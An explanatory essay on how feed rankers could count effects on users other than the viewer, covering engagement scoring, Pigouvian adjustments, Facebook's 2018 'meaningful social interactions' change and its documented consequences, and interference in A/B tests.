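# Counting effects on other users when ranking social media feeds

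## How showing a post to one user affects others

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, X or LinkedIn shows a user. The list is usually longer than anyone will read, so most of what people see is near the top. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking feeds, its users were missing 70% of the posts in theirs, according to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A recommender system, or feed ranker, is the software that orders the posts separately for each user, mainly by predicting how that user will respond to each one.

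The order of posts in a feed also affects people other than the user viewing it. Suppose the ranker puts a cousin's post at the top of Maria's feed. Maria may comment on the cousin's post or reshare it with her friends, and someone who sees the reshared post may send a hostile message to a neighbor it mocks. Economists call these effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people whose interests were not considered in the decision. Several platforms and researchers have tried or proposed ways to account for such effects in ranking.

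### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Platforms keep many details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual procedure from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The platform first filters out posts that break its rules. From the remainder, which can run to millions, it picks about 500 candidates that the user might want. Machine-learning models trained on past behavior then predict how likely the user is to click on, like, comment on or share each candidate, among other actions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight that reflects how much it values that action, then adds up the results to get the post's score. It sorts the candidates by score, then usually spreads them out a little so that one author or news story does not fill the screen.

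In symbols, the score of post $p$ for viewer $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid i,p)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions, $w_a$ is the weight on an action, and $P(a\mid i,p)$ is the predicted probability that viewer $i$ takes that action on seeing the post. Weights can be negative. Staff may set them by judgment, or an algorithm may tune them to raise some other number, such as how many users come back.

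X is unusually open about how it ranks posts. It released the code of its main feed, For You, in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the documentation that X (2026) published with the code contains the same formula. X later disclosed the weights, which Social Media Today reported in August 2026. They were about 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31 for blocking the author, −59 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

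An example with invented probabilities shows how these numbers combine into a score. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 0.4% chance of replying to it and a 1-in-100,000 chance of reporting it. The photo scores 0.010 + 0.020 − 0.002, or about 0.028. An angry political post with a 0.8% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 1-in-5,000 chance of a report scores 0.004 + 0.050 − 0.047, or about 0.007. Without the report term, the angry post would have scored higher than the photo, 0.054 to 0.030.

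So the ranker penalizes unpleasant posts according to what this particular viewer dislikes. For someone who enjoys the angry post and would never report it, the score stays at 0.054, however many people the post insults. Social Media Today likewise says that X's penalties apply to the feed of the viewer concerned and do little to the post's reach elsewhere. All fifteen predictions in X's documentation, from "favorite" and "reply" to "mute" and "report", concern actions by the viewer.

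Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from the user's moment-to-moment actions, and he argues that this narrowness is a great practical advantage for engineers. The ranker gets feedback on every post it shows, whereas nobody can trace next year's revenue or the health of a community back to one decision about one post. Engagement also serves the platform's larger aim fairly well. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments typically find 1–9% more daily active users over the long run with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones, and 10–99% more time spent.

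The formula is a simplification, and some real rankers already account for effects on people other than the viewer. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, since platforms add terms that penalize, for example, probable low-quality news. Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models in its public description of Facebook's Feed. One estimates how many additional comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it. Another estimates whether the viewer's interactions will encourage the administrator of a Facebook Page to share more content, though the benefit Meta has in mind is that the viewer will value that content. These two models predict other people's behavior and motivation, but don't estimate whether those people are better off.

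Cunningham adds a commercial reason to count effects on other users. When one user likes or comments, the platform becomes more valuable to everyone else, and some of them return more often. An experiment that tracks only the users whose feeds have changed will miss that gain. According to Cunningham, this is why platforms are generally willing to accept a small measured loss in retention in return for more engagement. In effect, they already place some value on effects on other users, though not as a separate term.

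### Externalities and Pigou's remedy

The idea of counting effects on other people comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. In the basic case in his *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), person A provides a paid service to person B and in doing so also helps or harms other people. A cannot charge the people who benefit or be forced to compensate those who are harmed. For example, a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, factory smoke dirties a whole town's washing, and rabbits from one landowner's game preserve spread over a neighbor's fields.

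Because A looks only at the private return, A does too little of what helps outsiders and too much of what harms them. Pigou saw that a better contract between A and B would not fix this, because the people affected are not parties to it. His remedy was state "bounties and taxes". His examples include special taxes on alcohol, and duties on petrol and motor cars that funded the upkeep of the roads. The right tax or bounty, called a Pigouvian adjustment, equals the marginal effect on others, which is the effect of one more unit of the activity. Once A pays the tax or receives the bounty, A's private calculation gives the same answer as one that includes everybody.

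A feed fits the pattern of an externality quite well. The platform serves the viewer in return for attention to advertisements, and the outsiders are the author, the friends affected later and the neighbor in the post. The fit is imperfect because hardly anything that passes between these people has a price. Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney (2020), in *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis*, argue for a broader definition. They would call any influence on a third party an externality if no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns private and social benefit. Their examples include online networks that support isolated people or harm them through bullying. They also list remedies other than prices, including moral norms, mutual monitoring, merger and centralized decision-making.

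Ranking is an unusual case because decision-making is centralized. Pigou's landowner and his neighbor run separate estates, so somebody has to move money between them. A platform decides what both the viewer and the viewer's friends will see, so it can include the tax or bounty in the ranking score without anyone paying. It may prefer not to, which is the argument for governments taxing platforms instead.

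Some proposals stay closer to Pigou's original tax. In *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, Lee and Sundaram (2026) propose replacing the recommender with an auction in which users bid for one another's attention. A tax would raise the cost of content with negative externalities such as polarization or misinformation. They tested the mechanism in simulations on common network shapes and one observed network.

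### The adjusted score

With a Pigouvian adjustment, the score of post $p$ for viewer $i$ becomes

$$S(i,p)=v_i(p)+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_j\,e_j(i,p)$$

The first term, $v_i(p)$, is the post's value to the viewer. In practice it would be something like the weighted sum of predicted actions described above, perhaps corrected using surveys.

For each other user $j$, the term $e_j(i,p)$ is the marginal effect on $j$, or how much better or worse off $j$ is if the platform shows this post to this viewer than if it doesn't. It is positive for an author who gets a kind reply and negative for a person who gets abuse. The term covers a single showing rather than the whole post, so it may be close to zero when the ten-millionth person sees a post that has already done great harm.

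The welfare weight $\omega_j$ sets how much a small gain to user $j$ counts in the total. Setting every $\omega_j$ to 1 counts everyone's gains equally, which is also a moral choice.

$\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much effects on others count relative to the viewer's own interest. At $\lambda=0$, the formula becomes an ordinary personalized score. At $\lambda=1$, the full Pigouvian adjustment, an effect on someone else counts exactly as much as an effect on the viewer, before welfare weights are applied. A platform might choose a value in between because it doubts its estimates or fears that viewers will leave if their feeds get worse.

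Suppose two posts compete for the top of one person's feed. Post A is worth 10 to the viewer and harms five other users by 1 each. Post B is worth 8 to the viewer and benefits one other user by 1. With all welfare weights at 1, A scores $10-5\lambda$ and B scores $8+\lambda$.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 0.2 | 9 | 8.2 | A |
| 1/3 | 8.33 | 8.33 | tie |
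| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | B |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | B |

B overtakes A when $8+\lambda>10-5\lambda$, or $\lambda>1/3$. Switching from A to B lowers the value to the viewer by 2 and raises the value to everyone else by 6 (five losses avoided and one gain added), so the threshold is 2/6, or 1/3. The order therefore flips once effects on other users get more than a third of the weight given to the viewer. When the viewer's preference is strong and the effects on others are slight, the threshold can be above 1, and then even the full adjustment does not change the order.

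If B takes the top place, A's author loses an audience, but B's adjusted score needs no extra deduction for that loss. A's own score already includes whatever its author would gain from being seen, so subtracting that gain from B's score as well would count it twice. Pigou considered a similar argument for counting the losses of old machinery's owners against the new machinery that ruins them. He called it a fallacy, because falling prices give buyers whatever the old producers lose. Feeds have no such prices, so his reasoning does not carry over directly.

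### How the effects reach other people

Showing a post to one user most directly affects its author, who benefits from any like or friendly comment the viewer leaves. This benefit is separate from what the viewer gets out of the post. Cunningham stresses its importance, since most people post for the joy of it, with little realistic hope of being paid. An ordinary ranking score includes the probability that the viewer will like the post, but gives that probability the same weight whether the author is a celebrity with a million likes or a newcomer with none.

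When a user replies to or reshares a post, the effect of showing it to them spreads to other people. A reshare puts the post in front of the user's own contacts, some of whom pass it on again. The size of this effect is hard to predict. Most posts spread very little. In one dataset that Narayanan cites, fewer than 1 tweet in 100,000 got 1,000 retweets. In a simplified simulation, he lowered the chance that users would see a post that would otherwise have reached most of a network. A 10% reduction made almost no difference, while a 20% reduction cut the post's reach tenfold. He notes that the figures depend on the model, but they show why $e_j$ cannot be a fixed amount per reshare, because one more showing may change nothing or may make a post go viral.

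Feedback also affects what people post next, and so what everyone can read later. Authors who get no response may stop posting. Cunningham thinks Facebook mismanaged this with its public content. It let copied posts proliferate, and good creators took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Facebook then tried paying creators, but this often backfired because people who post for money are often not the creators a platform wants. These losses build up over months and affect readers in general, so they are hard to trace to any single ranking decision.

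Showing a post to one user can also affect how others judge their own posts and what they learn to post. Pigou described a similar effect of comparison in a motorist who wants "the very latest thing" and gets scarcely any satisfaction from his car once a better model exists, even though his own car hasn't changed. On a social network, each like that a ranker brings to a post raises a public count, and other users may measure their own posts against it. They also learn from the count what sort of post gets attention. Narayanan cites research on American politicians, who became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts attracted more notice. Each viewer's click contributed a little to that change.

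Finally, a post can affect the people it attacks, even if they never see it. If they don't have an account, a sum over users leaves them out unless the platform deliberately extends it to include them. Their interests can directly conflict with the viewer's. Someone who enjoys a cruel joke about a classmate will like it, reply to it and share it, and each of these actions raises an ordinary ranking score. When a system predicts that a viewer will probably reply, that reply could be comfort for a grieving friend or the fortieth insult someone receives that day. Narayanan makes the same point about politics, noting that people who consume election misinformation may love it and so have no reason of their own to want less of it.

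### Three questions for any such system

The formula is based on changes in people's welfare, which no platform can observe directly, so a platform has to choose something it can record, such as comments received, posts written the following week, or reports of abuse. Each measure reflects some of the routes above and misses others. A platform that counts the replies a post provokes will capture conversation but also count quarrels as benefits, and one that measures how much authors go on to post will miss the effects on the people they write about.

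The standard way to estimate the effect of a feed change is an A/B test, in which a platform changes the feed for a random group of users and compares them with a control group. The comparison assumes that the change doesn't affect the control group. But on a social network, one person's behavior affects other people's experience "explicitly and by design", a phrase that *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) quotes from earlier work by Eckles and colleagues. This problem is called interference. For example, if a new ranker provokes its users into sending insults, and the insults affect people in both groups equally, both groups grow unhappier by the same amount. The measured difference is then zero, and the test doesn't detect the harm.

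Researchers can do better by separating the direct effect of a change on a user from the indirect effect, or spillover, that arrives through the user's contacts. This requires detailed data on who is connected to whom. Even then, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* warns that the result may not match the outcome for the system as a whole. Errors in these estimates can change rankings. If the platform in the earlier example estimates the harm from post A at 0.2 per person when it is really 1, the threshold for $\lambda$ rises from 1/3 to 1, and A stays at the top unless the platform applies the full adjustment.

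Once a platform rewards posts for benefiting other users, authors gain from making their posts appear to do so. Suppose post A's author recruits six friends whose accounts each register a benefit of 1. A's recorded effect on others rises from −5 to +1, the same as B's, so A ranks above B at every value of $\lambda$, although the five people it harms are no better off.

This does not require fraud. Cunningham describes two kinds of publisher: honest ones, who choose their most engaging headline from among the true ones, and dishonest ones, who choose from all possible headlines. Dishonest publishers have more to choose from, so false headlines are overrepresented among the most engaging. The same logic applies to any measure of social benefit that is easier to produce than the benefit itself. Publishing the ranking weights makes such measures easier to game, a risk that the Knight First Amendment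 Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised when Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023. About a week after X disclosed its weights in 2026, Social Media Today was telling brands that the best way to extend their reach was to optimize for resharing.

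## Facebook's 2018 change: ranking posts by the interactions they provoke

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed partly by how much interaction a post would prompt among other people. The company called this objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. What happened is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021, and journalists then obtained them.

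### Falling comments and two reasons for the change

Facebook's users liked, commented and reshared less and less during 2017. They also wrote fewer "original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and a photo shared when someone's dog dies. Those posts had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to reverse the trend. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect the growing amount of video and other professional content.

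Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the public a different reason. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other, so he told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of on finding them relevant content. He said he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

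In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses, and Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

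The two reasons are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The reasons conflict only when an interaction brings people back without doing them any good, and Facebook's new objective included no way to identify such interactions.

### How Facebook set the points

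Staff had very little time to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, quotes a December 2017 note about how to settle the weights through research "in a little over one month".

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

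Staff also looked at experiments in which Facebook had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So the weights partly reflected an effect on someone other than the viewer, namely whether the author would post again.

For the first half of 2018, Metz gives these values:

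| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30 points depending on the kind. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also be significant if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

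In this example of two invented posts, interactions between friends count at full value. The first is a wedding photo, and everyone who responds is a friend of the couple. The second is a political post from a Page, and everyone who responds is a stranger.

| | Wedding photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 80 × 1 = 80 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Reactions | 20 hearts × 5 = 100 | 40 angry faces × 5 = 200 |
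| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Significant comments | 3 × 30 = 90 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Subtotal | 270 | 1,165 |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **270** | **349.5** |

The political post scores higher because of its long comments, even though it has fewer interactions in all (95 against 103) and loses 70% of its points since its interactions are between strangers. Even between strangers, a long comment is worth nine points, as much as nine likes from friends. A comment counts as significant based only on its length, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" qualifies and "Congratulations!" doesn't.

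These totals describe interactions that have already happened. To rank a feed, Facebook had to predict them.

Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the survey research looked quite limited, since the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The timing is also a problem, because people who answered in 2017 were thinking of the comments they got under the old ranker. Once the new ranker began favoring posts likely to draw comments, the mix of comments people got could change, and the old answers might no longer apply.

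A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the scale at various strengths before launch. She also said MSI wasn't a "sea change", because ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

### Downstream MSI

Under a system designed for friends, posts from publishers and politicians could do well only if people reshared them. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes an internal Facebook explanation that MSI valued a post from the New York Times or Donald Trump for the chance that a viewer would reshare it and so give friends something to interact with, not for the chance that the viewer would like it. Facebook called the interactions that followed a reshare "downstream MSI".

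The process went roughly like this:

1. A newspaper's Page publishes an article, and the ranker considers it for Maria's feed.
2. A model predicts the likes, reactions, comments and replies that would pass between Maria and her friends as a result of her resharing it.
3. The ranker raises the article's score by an amount that depends on this prediction, so Maria is more likely to see it.
4. If Maria does reshare it, the article can appear in her friends' feeds, some of them may reshare it too, and the process repeats.

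In simplified form, the extra value of showing post $p$ to viewer $i$ is

$$D(i,p)=P(\text{reshare}\mid i,p)\times E[\text{MSI that follows}\mid \text{reshare}]$$

Suppose Maria has a 3% chance of resharing either a gardening guide or an article about gun control. If she reshares the guide, her friends will probably leave 10 likes, 2 hearts and 4 long comments, worth 140 points. If she reshares the gun control article, they will probably leave 4 likes, 6 reactions and 12 long comments, worth 394 points. The guide's score therefore rises by 0.03 × 140, or 4.2, and the article's by 0.03 × 394, or 11.8, regardless of which one Maria would rather read.

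Downstream MSI resembles the second term of the adjusted score, but it adds up interactions instead of changes in welfare, and no interaction had a negative value. If two of Maria's friends trade six long insults each, they produce 360 points. A third friend who tells them to stop adds another 30 if the comment is long enough. Quarrels may even score higher than friendly exchanges, since people are more likely to reply to an insult than to a word of thanks.

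The same interaction can also mean different things in different places. An employee pointed out in 2019 that people in Myanmar see a "haha" reaction on a serious post as an insult. At the time, Facebook still counted a "haha" the same as a heart.

The design makes more sense as an estimate of effects on usage. As Cunningham argued, comments bring other users back, and hostile comments can do this as effectively as kind ones. Counting both was reasonable if Facebook mainly wanted to stop the decline in activity, but to improve well-being it needed to tell them apart.

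### What happened to usage and satisfaction

Tests in August 2018 went much as Facebook had hoped, according to internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz read. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments kept falling, but more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

Accounts of time spent on Facebook don't entirely agree. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, reported on January 31, 2018 that Facebook was already touting a drop, which was too soon for MSI to explain much of it. An internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, lists revenue and the time users spent looking at their News Feeds among the things that MSI increased in 2018. Both could be right, since Facebook includes more than the News Feed, but the later note makes the change look like less of a sacrifice.

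Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. As promised, people did find posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the posts from close connections were also more trustworthy. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed these benefits.

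The commercial gains were uneven too. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to get people to open Facebook more often, and that ranking public content better would be more effective.

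### How publishers and parties responded

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. The BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," Peretti wrote. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

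Under the 2018 weights, those 16,000 comments would have been worth 480,000 points if all were long enough to count as significant, or 144,000 if they were also all between strangers. The self-care articles were unlikely to score as high.

Peretti had a business interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, while Breitbart's fell 46% and ABC News's 12%. Facebook had said it would show fewer posts from publishers, so the losses alone don't show that the algorithm rewarded anger. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher checked part of Peretti's complaint and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. An analysis of 13 other popular publishers and domains found the same pattern. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this and harm their audience's well-being.

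Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and said it had made the shift because of the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, "but ultimately 'you use what works.'" The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

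The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behavior, and nobody compared that party with one that the change didn't affect. Politicians may also want to blame an algorithm for their attack ads. But these parties were admitting to something unflattering, and several in different countries described the same incentive. Independent figures from Spain are harder to interpret. The risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, but the clashes themselves could account for much of the increase.

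Interference would hide most of this response from an ordinary A/B test, because a party's angrier posts reach the test and control groups alike.

### Facebook's replies

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said in response to the Journal's report, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook. Stone was answering a much bigger claim than the one in the company's memos, which was that the change gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative.

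Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the point when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. He added that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

Zuckerberg defended the change in October 2021, after Haugen testified to the Senate. In a letter to him, the Senate Commerce Committee summarized her allegation that Facebook's own research had shown that the change spread angry and divisive content, and that the company had declined to make fixes that would have reduced its profit. In a note that ABC News (2021) quoted, Zuckerberg said the company had shown fewer viral videos and more content from friends, knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. He presented this as evidence that the company did not put profits over people.

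It might be, if the company was worried about people leaving. Facebook gave up some of the time people spent on it, but it gained daily users and slowed the decline in comments, a decline that staff saw as a threat to the whole business. The lost time is good evidence that Facebook wasn't trying to maximize time spent, but much weaker evidence about whether it would give up MSI to reduce harm.

### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

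The internal documents are mostly about what people posted. Germano and colleagues tried to find out whether the change also affected users' political views.

They begin with a model of a platform that ranks news items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a "highlight", such as a like or share, adds a further $\eta$ (eta). People are more likely to click on items near the top, and they highlight only items close to their own views. The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more often. When the platform raises $\eta$, extreme items rise in the ranking, and moderate users see and click on them too. This increases engagement, but it also increases polarization and misinformation (defined in the model as the distance between what people read and the truth). The authors treat MSI as an increase in $\eta$ and propose taxing highlights as a remedy.

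The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight items. In the model, most people's information is near the truth, so their likes and shares push accurate items up. Which case applies seems to depend on the subject. Germano and colleagues cite a study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million US Facebook users, in which shares of political and world news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. So the same weight on sharing could improve the ranking of travel tips but worsen the ranking of political news.

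The authors tested the prediction about polarization with a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how the views of people exposed to Facebook changed after January 2018, then subtracted the change among people who were less exposed. The result estimates the effect of MSI if both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without it.

For Italy, the authors used 26,558 responses to surveys by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. The surveys didn't ask about Facebook, so the authors compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. About 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook. The authors counted anyone who chose "left", "right" or either extreme as non-moderate, and anyone from center-left to center-right as moderate. Before the change, 36% of respondents were non-moderate. In the analysis with the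 most controls, that share rose 4.6 percentage points more in the internet group than in the other group after the change.

They also measured affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their hostility toward others. It rose by 0.067 more in the internet group, on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57. That is about 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. The paper's text gives the effect as around 0.9, which doesn't match the estimates in its results.

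The American data come from the Pew Research Center, which did ask people which social networks they used. The study compares Facebook users with users of other social media, using 11,234 responses from six surveys between January 2016 and July 2019. Here only "very liberal" and "very conservative" respondents counted as non-moderate, and they made up 19% of respondents before the change. The estimated effect was between 4.4 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the controls. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

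The biggest difficulty is that other things happened in early 2018, including an Italian general election in March. The effect on non-moderate views becomes clear only from the third month after the change. The authors repeated the analysis without January to March and got slightly larger estimates, but the election could still have affected people's views afterward. They found no sign that the Italian groups were already diverging before the change, but the American surveys were too irregular to check this properly. Neither dataset records what people saw on Facebook, so an increase in extreme posts is only one possible explanation.

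Randomized experiments have had different results. During the three months before the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and removed reshares from the feeds of others. Both changes greatly affected what people saw and did, but neither significantly changed their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short to see an effect, and that changing a few users' feeds doesn't show what happens when the whole platform changes. The Polish party's behavior fits the second explanation, because a party has no reason to rewrite its posts for a small experiment. Still, the experiments are better evidence than the surveys about a feed's direct effect on its reader. If MSI did make people more extreme, much of the effect probably came through changes in what others posted, and the surveys can't isolate that.

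### Repairs

The angry reaction was the most obvious thing to fix. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline, correctly noting that hearts and sad faces got the same five points and that Facebook hadn't singled out anger. But the formula's problem was that it valued anger and affection equally. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and they didn't know that doing so would bring them more such posts.

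One employee had asked early on whether the extra weight would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019, according to Nieman Lab (2021), data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook considered reducing the weight of reactions that year but dropped the idea at the last moment. It cut the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points in 2020, then planned to cut it to zero around October 1. The final choice was between 0 and 0.5, and staff asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

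After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and they were just as active as before. So in this case, at least, Facebook could reduce harm without giving anything up. But the cut couldn't solve the whole problem. In the earlier example, removing the 200 points for angry faces lowers the political post's total from 349.5 to 289.5, but the arguments in the comments still keep it above the wedding photo's 270.

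The changes Facebook planned for October 2020 would also stop counting comments that users had deleted and those with only one character. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists another internal plan, to filter bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting out of the MSI figures. That plan comes closer to taking into account whether an interaction does anyone any good. But a filtered bullying comment would count as zero, while the person it targets would presumably want it to count as a loss.

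Reshares were harder to deal with because so much public content depended on them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted. Others then focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

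Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of content. She reported to colleagues in April 2020 that he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook "could go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

Facebook had introduced MSI as a measure of the good that people got from each other. Two years later, its researchers had evidence that part of the metric was spreading false and divisive posts, and Zuckerberg was judging a fix by whether it would lower MSI. In terms of the adjusted score, this condition meant that Facebook would count a harm to other users only if it could reduce that harm with almost no loss of interactions.

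Facebook also didn't always approve changes that staff expected to have little effect on engagement. Time magazine described a staff proposal to act against "manufactured virality", in which Pages build an audience from unoriginal content. These Pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from Pages but less than a fifth of Page views. Staff expected no loss in daily logins or in likes on other posts, yet Zuckerberg appeared to discourage further work on the proposal.

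Facebook was willing to go further in countries at risk of violence. An internal plan called *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* set out a one-month test in most of its highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would cover 4% of users there, with 1% as a control group and the other 3% divided among three changes:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that had already been reshared at least twice in a chain
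- removing downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts, instead of only civic and health posts

None of these requires Facebook to understand what a post says. The team wanted to avoid depending on that because its software for recognizing civic posts missed many of them in these countries, and because it thought changing how posts spread would be easier to defend than judging individual posts. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee commented that this had reduced inflammatory content. The planned test would measure misinformation and inflammatory posts, as well as MSI and how often people opened Facebook.

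In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects like politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Conversation and sharing in Meta's current ranking

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still ranks posts partly by the interactions they provoke. In its public description of Feed, Meta lists predictions of whether a post will start a back-and-forth discussion and whether the viewer's friends will comment if the viewer shares it. The estimate of extra comments and replies mentioned earlier is among the predictions Meta uses most. Meta also predicts how many more likes and shares a post will get if the viewer shares it. These predictions closely resemble downstream MSI, though Meta doesn't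 publish their weights.

Meta rewarded angry reactions in 2018, later ignored them, and now reduces a post's distribution when it predicts one. It also now uses surveys about whether a post was "worth your time" to predict which other posts a viewer will find worthwhile. Like X's penalties, though, both changes depend on the viewer's own response, so they miss posts that the viewer enjoys but that harm other people.

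Meta also uses the closeness of friends to make recommended videos more interesting to the viewer, whereas in 2018 Facebook used it to decide how much an interaction between two people was worth. In March 2026 Meta described "friend bubbles", which show a viewer that a friend has liked a recommended video. According to sysdesign-wiki, a third-party engineering wiki, a model estimates how close two people are, and Meta uses this estimate to choose which friends' interactions to show.

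## Experiments that measure effects on users who were not treated

If a new ranker also affects people in the control group, the difference between the groups in an A/B test may miss part of the ranker's effect or even have the wrong sign.

### What an ordinary A/B test leaves out

Suppose a platform tests a ranker that shows people more posts from friends who rarely get replies. Viewers find these feeds slightly duller and use the platform a little less. But they also get more replies themselves when their friends have the new ranker, and the replies bring them back. A simple model of the change in user $i$'s activity is

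$$Y_i=\beta Z_i+\gamma p_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ has the new ranker and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the share of $i$'s contacts who have it. The direct effect is $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is the spillover when all of a user's contacts have the new ranker. Let $\beta$ be −1% and $\gamma$ be +3%.

If the platform gives the new ranker to a random half of its users, about half of each user's contacts will have it, whichever group the user is in. Activity rises by 0.5% in the treated group (−1 + 1.5) and by 1.5% in the control group. The measured effect is therefore −1%, and the platform abandons a ranker that would have raised activity by 2% (−1 + 3) if everyone had it. A bigger test would only estimate the same −1% more precisely.

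The platform needs to know the total treatment effect, which *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* defines as the difference between two alternative universes, one where everyone gets the treatment and one where nobody does. The platform cannot observe both. An A/B test can stand in for them only under the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), the assumption that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. In the example, SUTVA fails because $p_i$ affects $Y_i$.

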